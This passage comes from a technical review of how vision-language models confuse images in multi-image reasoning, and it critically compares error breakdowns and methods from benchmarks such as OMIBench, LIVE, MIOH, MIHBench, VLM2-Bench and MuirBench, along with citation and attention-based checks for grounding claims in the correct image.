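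### Two breakdowns of the same errors

Chen and colleagues give two different accounts of how common each cause is:

| Cause | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | 13% | 35% |
| Cross-image association | 29% | 30% |
| Logical reasoning | 41% | 25% |
| Misunderstood instructions | Not given | 10% |
| Total | 83% | 100% |

The two sets of figures appear to come from the same sample, since both passages describe responses that GPTScore marked as wrong and refer to the same chart. According to the appendix, annotators first removed responses that GPTScore had rejected by mistake, then chose the primary cause of each remaining error. One set of figures may come from an earlier draft. The paper is also inconsistent about how much work the machine-written drafts saved: about 20% in the main text and 60% in the appendix.

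The share of cross-image failures is nearly the same in both versions, so "about 30% of wrong answers" is a fair summary. For the rest, models fail mostly at logic in the main text, while perception is the largest problem in the appendix. Neither passage gives the number of responses or names the models. If there were 100 responses, the margin of error on 30% would be about nine points.

For 100 problems that OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro had answered, human reviewers found logical errors in 46% of the key steps. This is probably the same review in which experts looked for the first fatal error, since the published examples come from the same two models. The 46% is a share of steps, so it can't be compared directly with the 41% of wrong answers that the main text attributes to logic. It also doesn't show how often the models confused images.

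### What one label leaves out

Choosing a single cause for each response makes the shares add up to 100%, but it hides errors that occur together. Suppose a model miscounts the mugs in Photo 1 and then swaps Photos 2 and 3. If the miscount is the first fatal error, the response counts as a perception failure and the swap isn't counted.

Hypothetically, if 40 of 100 wrong answers include a confusion between images, but 12 of those also have an earlier fatal misreading, only 28 will get the cross-image label. The reported share would then be 28%, although the true share is 40%. Reasoning chains often start by describing the images, so a rule based on the first error is likely to favour perception errors over later ones.

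Some of the published example responses have more than one fault. In one biology problem, Gemini 3 Pro had to use a genetic tree to work out where Australia's feral rabbits came from. According to Chen and colleagues, it overlooked some of the tree's branches and then invented biological mechanisms to support its wrong conclusion. In a geometry problem, it assumed that a relationship suggested by Figure 1 also held in Figure 2, even though the figure had changed. That could count as a cross-image failure, because the model carried the relationship over from one figure to the other, or as a logical one, because it relied on a theorem that doesn't exist.

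The breakdown also covers only wrong answers. A swap that leaves the final answer unchanged will usually pass GPTScore, so annotators usually won't see it. The 30% therefore can't be used to estimate how many reasoning chains contain a wrong reference.

One alternative is to allow several labels per response. *BEAR-Bench* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of business and academic questions, did this for 62 responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its categories were also developed from errors rather than fixed in advance. Four researchers wrote free comments on 150 wrong responses, GPT-5.5-Pro grouped the comments, and the researchers refined the groups into five error types. None of the five covers mistaking one image for another, but the same procedure could be applied to a multi-image benchmark.

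Agreement between annotators would also help show how far to trust the labels. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance) for the correctness of their annotated problems and reference solutions. They report none for the causes of error, which involve more judgement.

### Error labels in other multi-image benchmarks

Other benchmarks from 2026 divide errors differently. In *MMR-Life*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,646 questions about everyday scenes, averaging 7.22 images each. They looked for the root causes of 140 errors from each of two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning errors made up 32%, failures of abstraction 17%, missing knowledge 17% and perception errors 12%. They don't list confusion between images as a separate cause.

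These figures may still include cases where a model mixed up two pictures. Li and colleagues classify 42% of the reasoning errors, or about 13% of all errors, as "temporal confusion". Many of their questions ask about the order of events across several pictures, so this label might cover both these mix-ups and errors where a model kept the pictures apart but misunderstood what happened first. The researchers also took 20 errors from each of seven types of reasoning, although models fail much more often on some types than on others. The percentages therefore don't represent the models' errors on the benchmark as a whole.

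*SSMNBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand people and objects seen from several viewpoints, does have a specific label, "Cross-Image Entity Linking", for failures to keep track of the same person or object between images. These failures make up 14.7% of what the paper calls image-level errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-72B. A separate group covers failures to combine views, and 67.2% of those involve conflicting information from different views. The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added together or compared with OMIBench's 30%. Classing failures to link images as image-level errors is also odd, because image-level errors are supposed to occur independently of combining views.

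*CRIT* (2026), which tests reasoning over images and text together, draws the clearest boundary between perception errors and choosing the wrong image. It sorted 75 wrong answers from GPT-4o and counted a perception error only if the model had found the relevant image and then misread it. Looking at the wrong image or paragraph was a separate "evidence localization" error. Under this rule, annotators of the kettle example would at least have to check which photo the model had used before deciding that it misread the colour. But the rule wouldn't identify every swap, because a model can find the right photo and still give it the wrong number.

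### Putting all the images into one picture

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about causes. They joined all the images for each problem into one large picture, in their original order, and left the question unchanged. If models struggle only because the problems are hard or contain a lot of visual information, joining the images should make little difference.

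GPT-4o's exact-match accuracy rose from 24.05% with separate images to 33.71% with a single composite image. In chemistry, it rose from 15.67% to 20.74%. Accuracy improved even though the original prompts could place each image next to the text about it, which a single composite doesn't allow. Chen and colleagues conclude that aligning and combining separate images is the main source of difficulty.

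The conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. The main text describes the improvement as consistent, but the appendix gives figures only for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Chen and colleagues assume that the composite keeps the input length the same, but a model may shrink a large picture or divide it into fewer visual tokens. As described earlier, Das and colleagues found that shorter visual sequences alone could improve performance. A vision encoder can also compare different parts of a composite before the language model receives them, which it can't do with separately processed images.

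Models can still get confused with a composite, since they can also merge objects from neighbouring parts of a single picture. The experiment measured only answers, and GPT-4o still got about two-thirds of them wrong with the composite. To find out whether the composite reduces wrong references, researchers would have to label the reasoning chains in both conditions.

Scores also seem to fall as the number of images grows, though some of the decline may reflect the subject. Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell below 15% on problems with six or more images. Chemistry problems have the most images, four on average, and Gemini 3 Pro scored lowest on them, with a GPTScore of 25.35%. Mathematics problems have the fewest, 2.35 on average, and it scored 62.56% on those. However, it scored highest on biology problems, at 71.31%, even though they average 3.07 images, more than mathematics problems.

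## Direct tests of existence, identity and comparison across images

One sentence in a reasoning chain can make several claims. "The kettle in Photo 1 is the one from Photo 2, but it looks smaller" is true only if both photos show a kettle, the two kettles are the same object, and it looks smaller in Photo 1. If the sentence is wrong, a grader may be unable to tell which claim is false. Short questions test each claim separately: whether an object is in a particular image, whether two images show the same individual, and whether the images allow the comparison at all. These tests still score only final-answer accuracy, but the answer nearly restates the claim being tested, so an error in the claim is less likely to go undetected.

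### Is this object in this image?

The largest of these benchmarks comes from *LIVE* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which arranges 1,871 everyday photos in 488 sets of four. About half of the sets contain similar photos, and the rest contain very different ones. The benchmark has 42,038 yes/no questions about objects, materials, colours, moods, actions and positions. The model is always given all four photos, but a question may concern one, two, three or all of them, as in "Is there a kettle in any of images A and C?" Half of the answers are yes, so guessing scores 50%.

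Qiao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and ten open models. The table shows the accuracy of five of them on the sets of very different photos:

| Model | One image asked about | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 83.8% | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.8% | 83.5% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 88.7% | 81.6% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
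| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1% | 57.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% |

Qiao and colleagues conclude that models do worse as a question covers more images. In these results, though, most of the drop occurs between one image and two, and several models partly recover at four.

The wording of the questions may explain some of this. Questions about more than one image ask whether an item is in "any" or in "each" of them, and every model did worse on "any". GPT-4o answered 87.3% of "any" questions and 98.3% of "each" questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 58.8% and 92.1% correctly. The researchers used items that appeared in all the photos when there were any, and otherwise used items that appeared in only some. Shared items are probably more prominent and so easier to spot.

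The same explanation may apply to another of the paper's findings, that models make more errors on very different photos than on similar ones. On questions about a single photo, each model's accuracy differed by at most 1.3 percentage points between sets of similar photos and sets of very different ones. On questions about two photos, all 11 models did worse on the very different sets, by 0.2 to 8.9 points. Very different photos have less in common, so they probably lead to more "any" questions. The results therefore don't show that a photo is harder to check when the others look different.

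LIVE's yes/no questions also reveal little about index swaps. For the questions whose answer is no, a language model proposed a plausible item that the photos' captions didn't mention. If that item is absent from all four photos, a model could ignore the image letters, look for the item in any photo and still answer every question correctly. In the running example, this is like asking whether Photo 1 has a toaster. Asking whether Photo 1 has a blue kettle would reveal more, because Photo 2 has one.

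Qiao and colleagues found better evidence that the other images interfere. For questions about one photo, they removed two of the three other photos. Scores rose for ten of the 11 models when the photos were similar and for nine when they were very different. InternVL2.5-26B's accuracy on similar photos rose from 88.5% to 94.1%, while GPT-4o's scores fell slightly. Removing photos also shortens the input, so the higher scores could come from either less interference or the shorter length. Shuffling the photos that a question asked about made little difference.

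The researchers also wrote 3,000 questions in a format that does test whether a model matches items to the right images. The model must list every image that contains an item, or answer "None", and gets credit only if the whole list is right. It therefore gets no credit if it sees a kettle in one photo and also lists another photo without one. With four images there are 16 possible lists, so a random one would be right about 6% of the time.

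Min, Kim and colleagues also use "which image" questions in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Their benchmark, MIOH, has 3,484 questions and 11,732 images, and covers the existence, number, attributes and positions of objects. Some questions are about the whole set ("Does any image contain a zebra?"), some compare images, and some ask for the one image that fits a description. The published examples have four or five answer options, so guessing would score 20% to 25% on questions like these.

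The 29 models averaged 36.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4%, GPT-5 63.1% and the best open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, 49.1%. Models scored highest on existence, but even there the number of images mattered a great deal:

| Model | Easy existence questions | Existence questions with eight images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.4% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Average of all models | 62.4% | 30.0% |

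Models averaged 34.2% on questions that required finding the right image, and only 26.7% when the description combined an object with an attribute, such as "red car". Min and colleagues infer that models can often detect that a red car is somewhere in the set but not identify which image shows it, which would be an almost pure reference failure. This evidence is indirect, however, because it compares averages over different questions, which may also differ in their number of options.

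In a further experiment that held the content constant, Min and colleagues asked models whether an object was in any of several images, then asked about each image separately and combined the answers. All the models they compared did better with separate questions, even though these give a model more chances to go wrong. For example, a model that wrongly sees a kettle in 5% of photos without one will report a kettle somewhere in about 19% of sets of four such photos (1 − 0.95⁴). Min and colleagues take the result as evidence that models fail when they combine images, though separate questions also mean shorter inputs. The advantage of separate questions shouldn't extend to questions that require comparison. As described earlier, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did much worse on MIRB when it had to answer for each image alone.

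### Is this the same individual?

A model can recognise a kettle in each of two photos without being able to tell whether they show the same kettle. Such a model will treat different objects as one or count the same object twice.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MIHBench*, tested existence, counting and identity with 4,000 yes/no questions. Half of the answers are yes, so chance is again 50%. The 2,400 existence questions ask whether an object is in all three images, and the 800 counting questions ask whether two images show the same number of an object. The 800 identity questions ask whether four images all show the same object. The four models, all open, scored as follows:

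| Model | Existence | Counting | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 74.00% | 53.13% | 71.38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.59% | 57.75% | 68.75% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | 75.75% | 55.13% | 51.88% |
| Mantis | 63.67% | 52.38% | 62.63% |

Accuracy alone doesn't show how heavily the models favored one answer. On counting questions, they answered yes only 6% to 11% of the time. On identity questions, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave answered yes 97% of the time, so its accuracy near 50% reflects a bias toward yes rather than random guessing.

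The identity questions are also easier than their name implies. When the answer is yes, the four images are views of one object from a video. When it is no, three are views of one object, and the fourth shows an object of a different category, chosen to look as different as possible. Given three views of a kettle and one of a chair, for example, a model can answer correctly by noticing the chair, without telling one kettle from another. A high score would therefore be little evidence about entity merges, but a low score is more striking because the questions are easy.

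Li and colleagues used Mantis to study what makes errors more likely. They extended the existence questions to sets of two to six images, with 800 questions for each size, and always put the image without the object last. Performance fell as the sets grew, though not at every step. In the identity task, the model overlooked the odd image more often when it came later or when more matching images surrounded it. Position may therefore explain part of the decline in the existence task, where the image without the object came later as the sets grew.

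They also tested whether errors on single images carry over to sets of images. They split each counting question into two, one per image, and compared the answers with the model's counts when given both images. In one example, the model correctly counted no traffic lights in Image 1 and wrongly counted two in Image 2. When given both images, it still counted two in Image 2 but also counted one in Image 1.

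The paper reports a correlation of 0.62 between errors on single images and errors on the "sibling" image in the joint response. This number is less informative than it looks because the researchers counted a sibling error only if there was already a single-image error. A sibling error without a single-image error, which would weaken the correlation most, was therefore almost impossible. The published figures imply that when the model made a single-image error, it also made a sibling error about three-quarters of the time. That could mean errors spread between images, or just that Mantis counts badly.

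To reduce errors, Li and colleagues propose Dynamic Attention Balancing, which evens out the attention that a model gives to each image. They had noticed a case in which a model missed a surfboard in the image that received less attention. If image k receives a share rₖ of the attention and the average share is r̄, the method changes the share to

r′ₖ = rₖ + α · (r̄ − rₖ)

With α set to 0.5, the method moves each image's share of attention halfway to the average. For two images, shares of 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.25 and 0.15. The method spreads each change equally over the image's tokens and applies only in parts of the model that attend substantially to images.

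The gains were small. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose by 1.7 points on existence, 1.1 on counting and 2.0 on identity, while InternVL2.5's counting score didn't change. The largest reported gain, from 51.88% to 55.25% for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave on identity, seems to be a misprint, because the precision, recall and share of yes answers in the same row imply 52.25%.

Balanced attention makes sense for a question about all the images, but it may not help a model that has to describe just one. PulseFocus, described earlier, instead concentrates attention on a single image. A reasoning chain probably needs both at different steps.

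Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *VLM2-Bench*, set a harder identity test. For each object, they collected four photos of it in different settings and four photos of other objects that share some of its features. For each person, they chose photos of other people that looked as similar as possible. The benchmark has 3,060 questions, some of which concern edited image pairs or videos rather than identity. The researchers tested GPT-4o and eight open models, of which the table shows the best:

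| Task | Chance | Humans | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these the same object? | 50% | 96.0% | 74.2% | 71.4% |
| How many different objects are there? | 34.9% | 94.2% | 80.6% | 41.7% |
| Which images show the same object? | 25% | 91.9% | 57.5% | 47.5% |
| Are these the same person? | 50% | 97.1% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| How many different people are there? | 34.9% | 92.9% | 90.5% | 58.0% |
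| Which images show the same person? | 25% | 91.2% | 47.0% | 69.0% |

Across all the tasks with a chance level, GPT-4o scored 60.4%, compared with 95.2% for humans and 33.7% for chance. It counted people almost as well as humans did, but scored 50% when asked whether two photos showed the same person. Some of this difference may arise because counting earns partial credit for near misses. GPT-4o may also tend to avoid judging whether two people are the same.

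The "same object" and "same person" questions guard against models that habitually answer yes. Each question pairs a statement with its negation, such as "X is Y" and "X is not Y", and the model scores only if it judges both correctly. The paper puts chance at 50%, which is right for a model that guesses once and answers both statements consistently. Two independent guesses would both be right only 25% of the time, so some scores below 50% may reflect inconsistent answers rather than poor vision.

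Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and three open models to reason step by step. This usually helped on the edited image pairs, where a model could list what each image contained and compare the lists. It made InternVL2.5 worse at grouping objects, and it helped almost no model match people. The researchers suggest that language conveys the details needed for matching poorly. A model may describe the same feature differently in two photos or leave out the detail that distinguishes them, and faces are especially hard to put into words. If so, writing out more steps could cause identity errors in a chain of reasoning. For example, "a kettle with a black handle" may fit two different kettles, and later steps can draw on that description instead of the photos.

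### Can this comparison be made at all?

To invent a comparison, a model must accept that both images show something when at least one doesn't. *MUIRBENCH* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice missing information by pairing each of its 1,300 answerable multiple-choice questions with an unanswerable version. The benchmark uses 11,264 images. Guessing scores 24.0% and humans score 93.2%.

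The researchers made each unanswerable version by changing as little as possible. Suppose the original question is "Is the kettle in Photo 1 the same colour as the kettle in Photo 2?", with the options "yes", "no" and "none of the choices". They could make it unanswerable in three ways:

| What changes | Share of unanswerable questions | Kettle example |
|---|---|---|
| The images | 24.2% | Replace Photo 1 with the office photo |
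| The question | 35.3% | Ask about the kettle in Photo 3 instead |
| The options | 40.5% | Remove "no", the correct answer |

In each case, the right choice is now "none of the choices". A model can't get both versions in a pair right by always choosing the most plausible option or always choosing "none". But a model that always chose "none" would still score about 50% overall, slightly more than the 49.35% of Gemini Pro, one of the better models in the study.

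GPT-4o had the highest accuracy of the 20 models in the main test, 68.0%, but scored 26.8 points lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Since the test has equal numbers of each, GPT-4o must have got about 81% of the answerable questions right and 55% of the unanswerable ones. It therefore picked a substantive answer to about 45% of the unanswerable questions. Gemini Pro's gap was 21.5 points, which implies that it did so for about 61% of them.

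These figures don't measure how often models invent comparisons. When the researchers removed the correct option, the images still supported the comparison, and the model only had to notice that the right answer wasn't on the list. GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Mantis all struggled with these items but did relatively well when the question had been changed, so the overall rate probably overstates how readily they accept a comparison that the images don't support. Many of the items with a changed image or question don't involve comparison at all, because the benchmark's 12 tasks include reading diagrams and recognising actions.

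The test's multiple-choice format can also make errors either more or less likely than in a reasoning chain. It pressures a model to choose one of the answers, while in a chain the model can avoid a comparison that it can't make. But the format also reminds the model that "none" is possible, whereas nothing in an ordinary chain prompts it to check that Photo 3 has a kettle before it writes about the kettle's size.

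Other benchmarks can reward comparing objects that aren't there. MIHBench has 400 counting questions whose expected answer is yes, and in 200 of them neither image contains the object. For example, if neither of two photos has a kettle, the expected answer to "Are there the same number of kettles?" is yes, because both counts are zero. An answer of no may be a response to the question's false premise rather than a miscount, which could explain part of the models' strong tendency to answer no.

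Wang and colleagues later added overall scores for several newer models. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 64.9% and the open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B 54.8%, both below GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues didn't give separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, so it's unclear whether the newer models were better at declining to answer. All of these models, including GPT-4o and the version of Gemini Pro behind the figures above, date from 2024 or earlier.

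GPT-4o did better on OMIBench when it was given all the images as one picture, but on MuirBench, joining the images lowered its accuracy from 68.0% to 60.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a joined picture loses detail and makes it harder to connect phrases in the prompt to the right part of the picture. The two benchmarks contain very different questions, so both results may be right, but joining images isn't a reliable way to prevent reference errors.

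### What a short question can establish

A wrong answer helps narrow down the cause of an error, especially when researchers change only one thing between questions. In MIOH, harder photos can't explain the drop from separate to joint questions, because both use the same photos. A single yes/no answer is much less informative, because mixing up two images can look the same as misreading one, and the model may simply tend to say yes.

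Two questions about the same item separate these explanations better. Suppose a researcher asks whether there is a blue kettle in Photo 1 and then whether there is one in Photo 2:

| Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Correct |
| Yes | No | The model swapped the photos |
| Yes | Yes | It copied the kettle to both photos, misread a colour or tends to say yes |
| No | No | It missed the kettle or tends to say no |

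Showing the model Photo 1 alone would help interpret the third pattern. If the model still reports a blue kettle, Photo 2 can't be the source. The merged-caption test described earlier used this kind of control. LIVE's lists of matching images contain much of the same information as the paired questions, but exact scoring gives every wrong list the same score, so researchers would have to publish the lists to show which errors were swaps.

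Passing such a test is weak evidence that a long chain is correct, partly because a chain contains many claims. GPT-4o correctly answered 94.6% of LIVE's questions about one photo in a similar set. If every claim in a chain carried the same risk, and the errors were independent, about 43% of chains with ten claims would contain at least one error (1 − 0.946¹⁰). The actual rate may differ because LIVE's wrong items were chosen to be tempting, a model writing its own chain can choose what to mention, and one mistake often leads to another.

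A short question also sets a different task from a reasoning chain. It names the object and the image, so the model only has to check whether they belong together. Late in a chain, the model has to choose the object and the image itself, and its earlier steps may already contain a mistake or an ambiguous "it". It could correctly answer that the blue kettle is in Photo 2 and still write "the blue kettle in Photo 1" when it compares the kitchens.

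A model's answer and its description can disagree even within one short response. Under LIVE's instructions, models answer yes or no first and then explain. In one case, the question was whether any of several images showed uniforms on display in a museum. Qwen3-VL-32B answered no, then described the museum display in Image 3. The yes/no score counts this response as an error, although the description was right. A model could also answer "yes" correctly but name the wrong image in its description, and the score would not record that error.

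## Checking each claim against the image it names

The short questions in the previous section test claims that a researcher has chosen. A grader can apply the same method to a finished reasoning chain by turning its steps into short questions for a verifier, which may be a person or another vision-language model. This check uses the images themselves, unlike the text-only matching in MMRB.

### The procedure

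For each step in the chain, the grader does the following:

1. Split the step into claims, including anything it presupposes. "The kettle in Photo 3 is smaller" presupposes that Photo 3 has a kettle.
2. Work out from the text which image each claim is about, and replace words like "it" or "the kitchen" with the image number.
3. Show the verifier that image alone and ask whether the claim is true of it.
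4. Ask the same question about each of the other images, one at a time.
5. For a comparison, check that each image shows the thing compared. If both do, show the two images together and test the comparison itself.

Suppose a model writes this faulty chain about the kettle photos:

1. Photo 1 has a blue kettle and three mugs.
2. Photo 2 has a red kettle and a blue kettle.
3. The kettle in Photo 3 is smaller than the one in Photo 2.
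4. Photo 3 has four mugs.

A verifier that made no mistakes would give these results:

| Step | Claim | True of the named photo? | Other photos it is true of | Reading of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photo 1 has a blue kettle | No | Photo 2 | Index swap |
| 1 | Photo 1 has three mugs | No | Photo 2 | Index swap |
| 2 | Photo 2 has a red kettle | No | Photo 1 | Entity merge |
| 2 | Photo 2 has a blue kettle | Yes | None | Entity merge |
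| 3 | Photo 3 has a kettle | No | Photos 1 and 2 | Invented comparison |
| 3 | Photo 2 has a kettle | Yes | Photo 1 | Invented comparison |
| 4 | Photo 3 has four mugs | No | None | Perception error |

When a grader splits a step into single claims, those from a merge or an invented comparison can look like swaps. The grader can tell them apart only by checking the rest of the step. In step 1, both claims fit the same wrong photo. In step 2, one kettle belongs to Photo 2 and the other to Photo 1. In step 3, a comparison presupposes the false claim. The grader therefore has to record which step each claim came from.

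The other kind of merge, "Photos 1 and 2 show the same kettle", fails only the joint test. Each photo shows a kettle, but the kettles are different colours.

This procedure combines published components but is not a validated benchmark, so its error rate on real chains is unknown. It also needs many questions, because it tests each claim against each photo separately. A chain with 20 claims takes 60 questions for three photos and 120 for six.

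### The closest published pipeline

*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pipeline for answers that cite moments in a video, its audio or a figure. One model picks out the sentences that describe something observable. A second resolves their pronouns and splits them into single facts, and a third checks whether the cited material supports each fact.

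To test the pipeline, the researchers had people label 80 responses from four models to 20 questions. The best model reached 84.2% balanced accuracy at picking out observable sentences. Judging whether a source supports a fact was harder, and the best F1 was 73.1.

The pipeline's overall score correlated at 0.86 with the score from human labels, compared with 0.58 for the best method that simply asked a model to rate each sentence. Much of this agreement probably comes from coverage, the share of observable sentences that have any citation, where the correlation was 0.97. The correlations for citation precision and recall were only 0.65 and 0.59, so the pipeline is evidently much better at detecting missing citations than wrong ones.

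It also checks each fact only against the sources cited for it. That can reveal a wrong citation but not where the fact came from, so the procedure above checks the other images too.

Using the pipeline, Wan and colleagues found another case where final-answer accuracy doesn't show a difference between models. On 100 video questions that require reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 86.0% correctly while citing their evidence, but Pro's combined score for coverage and citation quality was 41.8 out of 100 and Flash's was 56.9.

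### A checklist of visual premises

The method in *Grounding the Score*, called explicit visual premise verification, needs fewer calls because it reads the image only once. The model solving the problem must write a checkable statement beside each step that relies on the image, such as "the radius is 2", or mark the step as not visual. A separately trained extractor lists the numbers, relations and structures it finds in the image, without seeing the solution. A matching rule then gives each of the M statements a support score pⱼ between 0 and 1, and the method combines these into one reliability score for the whole chain:

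r = exp((1/M) · Σ log(ε + pⱼ))

This is a geometric mean, with a tiny constant ε (one millionth) to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The score sets a gate, α, which scales the reward of every visual step:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5)))

adjusted reward = α · original reward

The original reward comes from a step verifier and runs from −1 to 1. Steps that don't rely on the image keep their original reward.

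If three statements each have a support score of 0.9, r is 0.9 and α is 0.98, so the rewards hardly change. If one of the three has no support, r falls to about 0.009 and α to 0.007. A reward of 0.8 then shrinks to 0.006, and a penalty of −0.8 shrinks to −0.006, so a single unsupported statement also almost cancels the penalty on a visual step that the verifier correctly marked as wrong.

The researchers trained a step verifier to use with this method. On VisualProcessBench, the set of human-labelled steps described earlier, the verifier reached an F1 of 67.46, compared with 62.00 for VisualPRM-8B, an existing process reward model. Adding the method to other judges raised the F1 of Qwen3-VL-235B from 58.51 to 65.45 and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.13 to 68.64.

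The gate may not explain these gains. It shrinks a reward but never changes its sign, and the paper describes counting a step as correct when its reward is above zero. Under that rule, the gate couldn't change any label. The reported scores vary slightly with the gate's settings, however, so the actual scoring may have differed from the description. The other judges also received the list of extracted facts, which may have helped them more than the gate did.

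The gate can matter when the rewards rank whole solutions. In a second test, InternVL2.5 models wrote eight solutions to each problem in six benchmarks, and a reward model chose one:

| Model writing the solutions | Single solution | Chosen by VisualPRM | Chosen with premise verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.84% | 41.40% | 41.67% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 37.23% | 45.80% | 46.75% |
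| InternVL2.5-38B | 45.44% | 50.70% | 55.22% |

Most of the improvement for the two smaller models comes from choosing among eight solutions at all, since VisualPRM does almost as well.

The paper uses one image per problem and reports no test with several. Its extracted facts don't include an image number, so a simple extension to several images could miss cross-image reference errors. If a grader pooled the facts from all three kettle photos, "Photo 1 has a blue kettle" would match a fact from Photo 2 and pass. Keeping a separate list of facts for each photo would fix this, because the grader could compare a claim with the list for the photo it names and then with the others. Three photos would need only three extractions, however many claims the chain made.

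The matching rule would also need work. It treats two names as the same object if they share at least half of their distinct words. "The red kettle" and "the blue kettle" share two of four, so they match. Numbers match if they differ by less than 15%, so a claim of seven mugs would match a photo with eight.

Human checks of the inputs for 534 problems found that 82% of the extracted facts were correct, but only 74% of the relations were. In 5.9% of the steps that needed the image, the models failed to declare that they were using it. The rate was 10.6% for the smallest model and 1.2% for the largest.

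### Citation precision and recall for images

If a model cites an image after each sentence, a grader can score the citations directly. *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026) scores citations this way in long answers to Reddit questions about users' photos. A search system supplies text passages and images, and the model must cite them. For the test set of 1,000 questions, annotators checked about 3,000 individual facts in the reference answers against 5,100 supporting documents.

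The scores for a model's own answer work at the level of sentences. GPT-4.1 gives each sentence a support score s of 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none), and the benchmark averages these over all sentences:

recall = average of s(sentence, all its cited documents together)

precision = average of s(sentence, one cited document), taken first over the sentence's citations

Applied to the kettle photos, with one sentence at a time, the scores would be:

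| Sentence | Photos cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| This kitchen has three mugs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| This kitchen has three mugs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| This kitchen has three mugs | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The kitchen with the blue kettle has more mugs than the one with the red kettle | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes that each photo alone gives partial support. It scores the same as the row above, although the comparison needs both photos and the simple count needs only one. Low precision on comparisons therefore doesn't show that the references are wrong. Wan and colleagues define precision by whether a source is necessary, which would suit comparisons better, but their judge also assesses one source at a time.

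Song and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two open 72-billion-parameter models. The models' citation F1 ranged from 66.7% to 79.1% when the search returned only text, and from 17.0% to 53.1% when it returned only pictures. Mixing text and pictures lowered the precision of image citations, averaged over the four models, from 46.9% to 26.8%, while the precision of text citations fell only from 75.2% to 71.9%.

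Part of the gap between text and images may arise because fewer sentences have a picture that fully supports them. A picture can show a gear, for example, but often can't show what the gear is for. GPT-4.1 may also be worse at recognising support in pictures than in text. Its scores agreed well with human ratings of 600 answers, with correlations of 0.90 for recall and 0.80 for precision, but these figures combine text and images.

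A change in procedure gives better evidence that the models misread pictures in context. Song and colleagues had each model write down what every document showed before it saw the question or the user's photo, and then answer from those notes. The precision of image citations rose from 26.8% to 56.0%, probably because the model could no longer read into a picture what the question led it to expect. Testing a claim on one image at a time removes the influence of the other images but not of the claim itself, so a verifier might also do better if it described each image before it saw the claim.

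### Recovering the image from attention

Many reasoning chains don't cite images, or cite them wrongly. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) instead recovers a claim's source from the model's attention. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. The method uses eight of the 1,536 heads in Qwen3-VL-30B.

To choose the eight attention heads, the researchers took 90 questions with known evidence, replaced the evidence with material from another document, and measured how much each head's attention to that position dropped. A large drop means the head responds to the content, not just the position. To attribute a new answer, the model processes the document, question and answer once. The method averages the eight heads' attention over each image's tokens and selects the highest-scoring image, along with any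 that score at least 80% as high.

On questions whose evidence was a single image, the results were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, asked to name the source | 0.477 | 0.871 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4, asked to name the source | 0.653 | 0.831 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, attention from eight heads | 0.750 | 0.804 | 0.776 |

An image counted as correct only if its ID matched exactly. On a later set of 718 image questions, the attention method reached an F1 of 0.942 without readjustment, a score that Tran and colleagues attribute to easier documents. The method beat prompting by a wide margin on Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 3.2 but did slightly worse than prompting on InternVL3.5, with an F1 of 0.697 against 0.712.

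The method is weaker where reference errors are most likely. Of the 15 answers with the lowest scores, seven involved nearly identical images, such as the English and Spanish versions of one poster. Comparisons between photos also usually need at least two sources. On MCiteBench, another citation benchmark, the method matched the full set of sources for only 18.3% of questions that could need several, compared with 21.3% for GPT-4o. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with closed models.

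The claim-by-claim check could also compare the image that a step names with the image recovered from attention. If a step places a blue kettle in Photo 1 but the attention points to Photo 2, a swap seems more likely. But Tran and colleagues measured how well the method finds the evidence for a finished answer. The method might point to Photo 2 because that photo has a blue kettle, even if the model had used Photo 1 and got the colour wrong.

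### Pronouns, presuppositions and chance matches

Splitting the steps can itself introduce errors. The checker works out which image each reference means from the text before looking at the images, because a generous reading of a vague reference can hide a swap. If the text doesn't settle which image is meant, the reference should count as ambiguous.

When Wan and colleagues left pronouns unresolved, the F1 between Gemini 3 Pro's facts and human-written ones fell from 81.8 to 79.8. This small drop may understate the problem, because the measure counts shared words, and "Photo 1 has three mugs" shares four of its five words with "Photo 2 has three mugs."

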